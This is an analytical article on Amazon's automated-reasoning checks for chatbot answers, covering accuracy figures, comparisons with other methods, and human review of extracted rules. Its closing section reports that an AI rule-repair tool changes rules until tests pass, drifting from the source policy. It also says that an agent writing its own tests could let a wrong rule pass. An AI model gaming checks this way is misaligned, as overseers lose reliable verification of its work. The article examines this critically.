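The accuracy figures below are AWS's own. An and colleagues, nearly all of whom work there, have not made their test data public. They started from ConditionalQA, a collection of questions about policy documents with human-labelled answers, and created wrong answers by removing conditions, reversing answers or merging contradictory ones. This gave 377 valid and 186 other examples from 59 documents. They ran each example three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions, and used the rules as the language model had extracted them, without human review.

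When all three translations had to agree, the system accepted 179 answers, of which 169 (94.4%) were valid. It did not accept 962 of the 1,131 valid answers (85%).

The paper's main figure, a "soundness" of 99.4%, is the share of all 1,689 decisions that were not wrong approvals, of which there were 10. By this measure, a system that never approved anything would score 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention and report the other measures beside it. They chose it because customers wanted to know how often a request would lead to a wrong approval.

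The "up to 99% verification accuracy" in the 2025 announcement is a different number. According to AWS, it is the share of findings that are correct when the translation is unambiguous, so it excludes cases where translation visibly failed.

The most useful figure for someone reading an approved answer is the share of approved answers that are right, which depends on how often the chatbot is right. About two thirds of the test answers were valid. With the same error rates in checking, about 99.4% of approved answers would be right for a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, but only about 89% for one that is right half the time.

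The paper also compares the system with other methods:

| Method | Answers accepted | Truly valid | Valid answers not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's system, three translations must agree | 179 | 94.4% | 85% |
| Amazon's system, two of three must agree | 205 | 93.2% | 83% |
| Amazon's system, one translation | 344 | 92.2% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 671 | 92.7% | 45% |
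| LINC, an earlier system that also uses logic | 76 | 98.7% | 93% |

Requiring agreement removed 17 of 27 wrong approvals, but also 148 of 317 correct ones. If random slips in translation had caused nearly all the wrong approvals, this requirement should have removed almost all of them. An and colleagues don't break down the causes of the remaining ten, but the unreviewed rules may have caused some.

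A language model that simply read the policy and judged the answers accepted 622 valid ones, more than three times as many as Amazon's system, and its approvals were right nearly as often. But it also approved 49 invalid answers, compared with Amazon's 10, which matters if each mistake could lead to a lawsuit. Amazon's system also cites the rules behind each verdict, so people can check its reasoning.

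The chatbot can use the solver's feedback to revise a rejected answer. On policies from six companies, the share of approved answers rose from 9% to 46% after three revisions. Repeated attempts also give wrong answers more chances to pass. In a separate test of 14 questions that could not be answered from the source text, the system approved an answer to one when allowed up to ten revisions. The methods that used language models as judges approved answers to between 9 and 14 of the questions.

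### How well people review formal rules

Human review improved the results in the Ryanair case. Before people revised the rules, the system approved 11 of 44 valid answers and 2 of 18 that were not valid. Afterward, it approved 20 of the valid answers and none of the others. The sample is small, and reviewers had run some of the tests while revising the rules, with only about a third held back. With no wrong approvals among 18 answers, the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as about 15%.

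The revision took "several person-hours" for one airline's refund policy. Reviewers spent some of that time on exceptions that appeared far from the rules they modified. The policy first denies refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and later grants them in special circumstances, such as when the airline refused to let a passenger board. The language model had translated both as rules without exceptions. The solver returned IMPOSSIBLE and identified the two contradictory rules, so reviewers knew where to look. The thirteen-month rule doesn't contradict any other rule, so it wouldn't trigger this warning.

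Longer documents need much more review. The system extracted 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables from 274 pages. At two minutes per rule, an expert would need about 49 hours to read the rules once, not counting the time to check the variable descriptions that the rules' meaning depends on.

AWS tries to let people who don't know logic review the rules. Staff can read each rule as an English sentence in a fixed "if ... then" form. Since February 2026, they can also trace each rule back to the source document (AWS, *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document*, 2026). A "fidelity report" scores how much of the document the rules cover and how accurately. AWS suggests sharing the source view with the document's authors, so they can verify the policy without reading the formal rules. This should help them find sentences that have no rule. But if the view shows only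 that one rule is based on the sentence about 12 months, they can't tell from it whether the rule uses > or ≥.

An and colleagues didn't measure which errors staff catch. The closest evidence comes from studies of people reading other kinds of formal specification, and much of it is discouraging. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) reports a multi-year study of linear temporal logic, a small language for statements about what must always or eventually happen. Participants made errors in all three categories of question. *STL* (2023) describes an experiment in which people, including some with no previous training in formal methods, judged whether formal constraints would keep a system safe and let it reach its goal. It concluded that such specifications are not inherently readable and found that the experts were overconfident about how readable they are.

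Temporal logic is probably harder than a leave policy, since Amazon's rules are mostly if-then statements. Still, the overconfidence is a concern for any process that relies on a person's approval.

People can review a specification much more accurately when software shows them what it allows. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, studied people reviewing changes to the rules that decide which requests a cloud system accepts. Their tool calculates exactly which requests a policy allows, and a language model simplifies the description. The tool then measures how closely the simpler version matches the calculation and rejects poor matches. On the hardest part of the task, reviewers' accuracy rose from 39% to 93%. This supports Amazon's idea of showing staff concrete situations, though it doesn't show that Amazon's particular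 scenarios would work as well.

### When AI repairs the rules

AWS has since automated more of the review. In June 2026, *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* announced tools that diagnose failed tests and propose changes to the rules. AWS says that, for a policy with 10 to 30 rules, the tools replace several rounds of expert diagnosis and editing with a single step of review and approval, but it gives no measured times.

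Its own example shows what can go wrong in that step. A policy grants parental leave after six months of service, and a test fails because the rule also covers a part-time employee with eight months. The tool replaces the rule with one that makes part-time employees ineligible, and all four tests then pass. But unless another rule covers full-time employees, the policy no longer entitles them to leave, and a correct "yes" to one of them would no longer be VALID. The obvious repair was to add a full-time condition to the old rule.

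Reviewers may well miss this, because AWS advises them to trust the test results over the list of changes. But AWS also warns that the tool works towards passing the tests and can drift from the source document, so it recommends comparing fidelity reports from before and after the changes. A test with a full-time employee would also help, but someone would have to think of writing it.

AI may now write the tests too. AWS's *Agent Skills for Automated Reasoning policies in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes instructions that let a coding agent build a policy, review it, write tests and fix the failures. In one run, the agent turned three sentences about leave into six rules and four variables. The post recommends checking the result because extraction can vary between runs. If the agent takes its expected answers from the extracted rules instead of the handbook, the expected answer for an employee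 with exactly 12 months will be a refusal, and the incorrect 13-month rule will pass.
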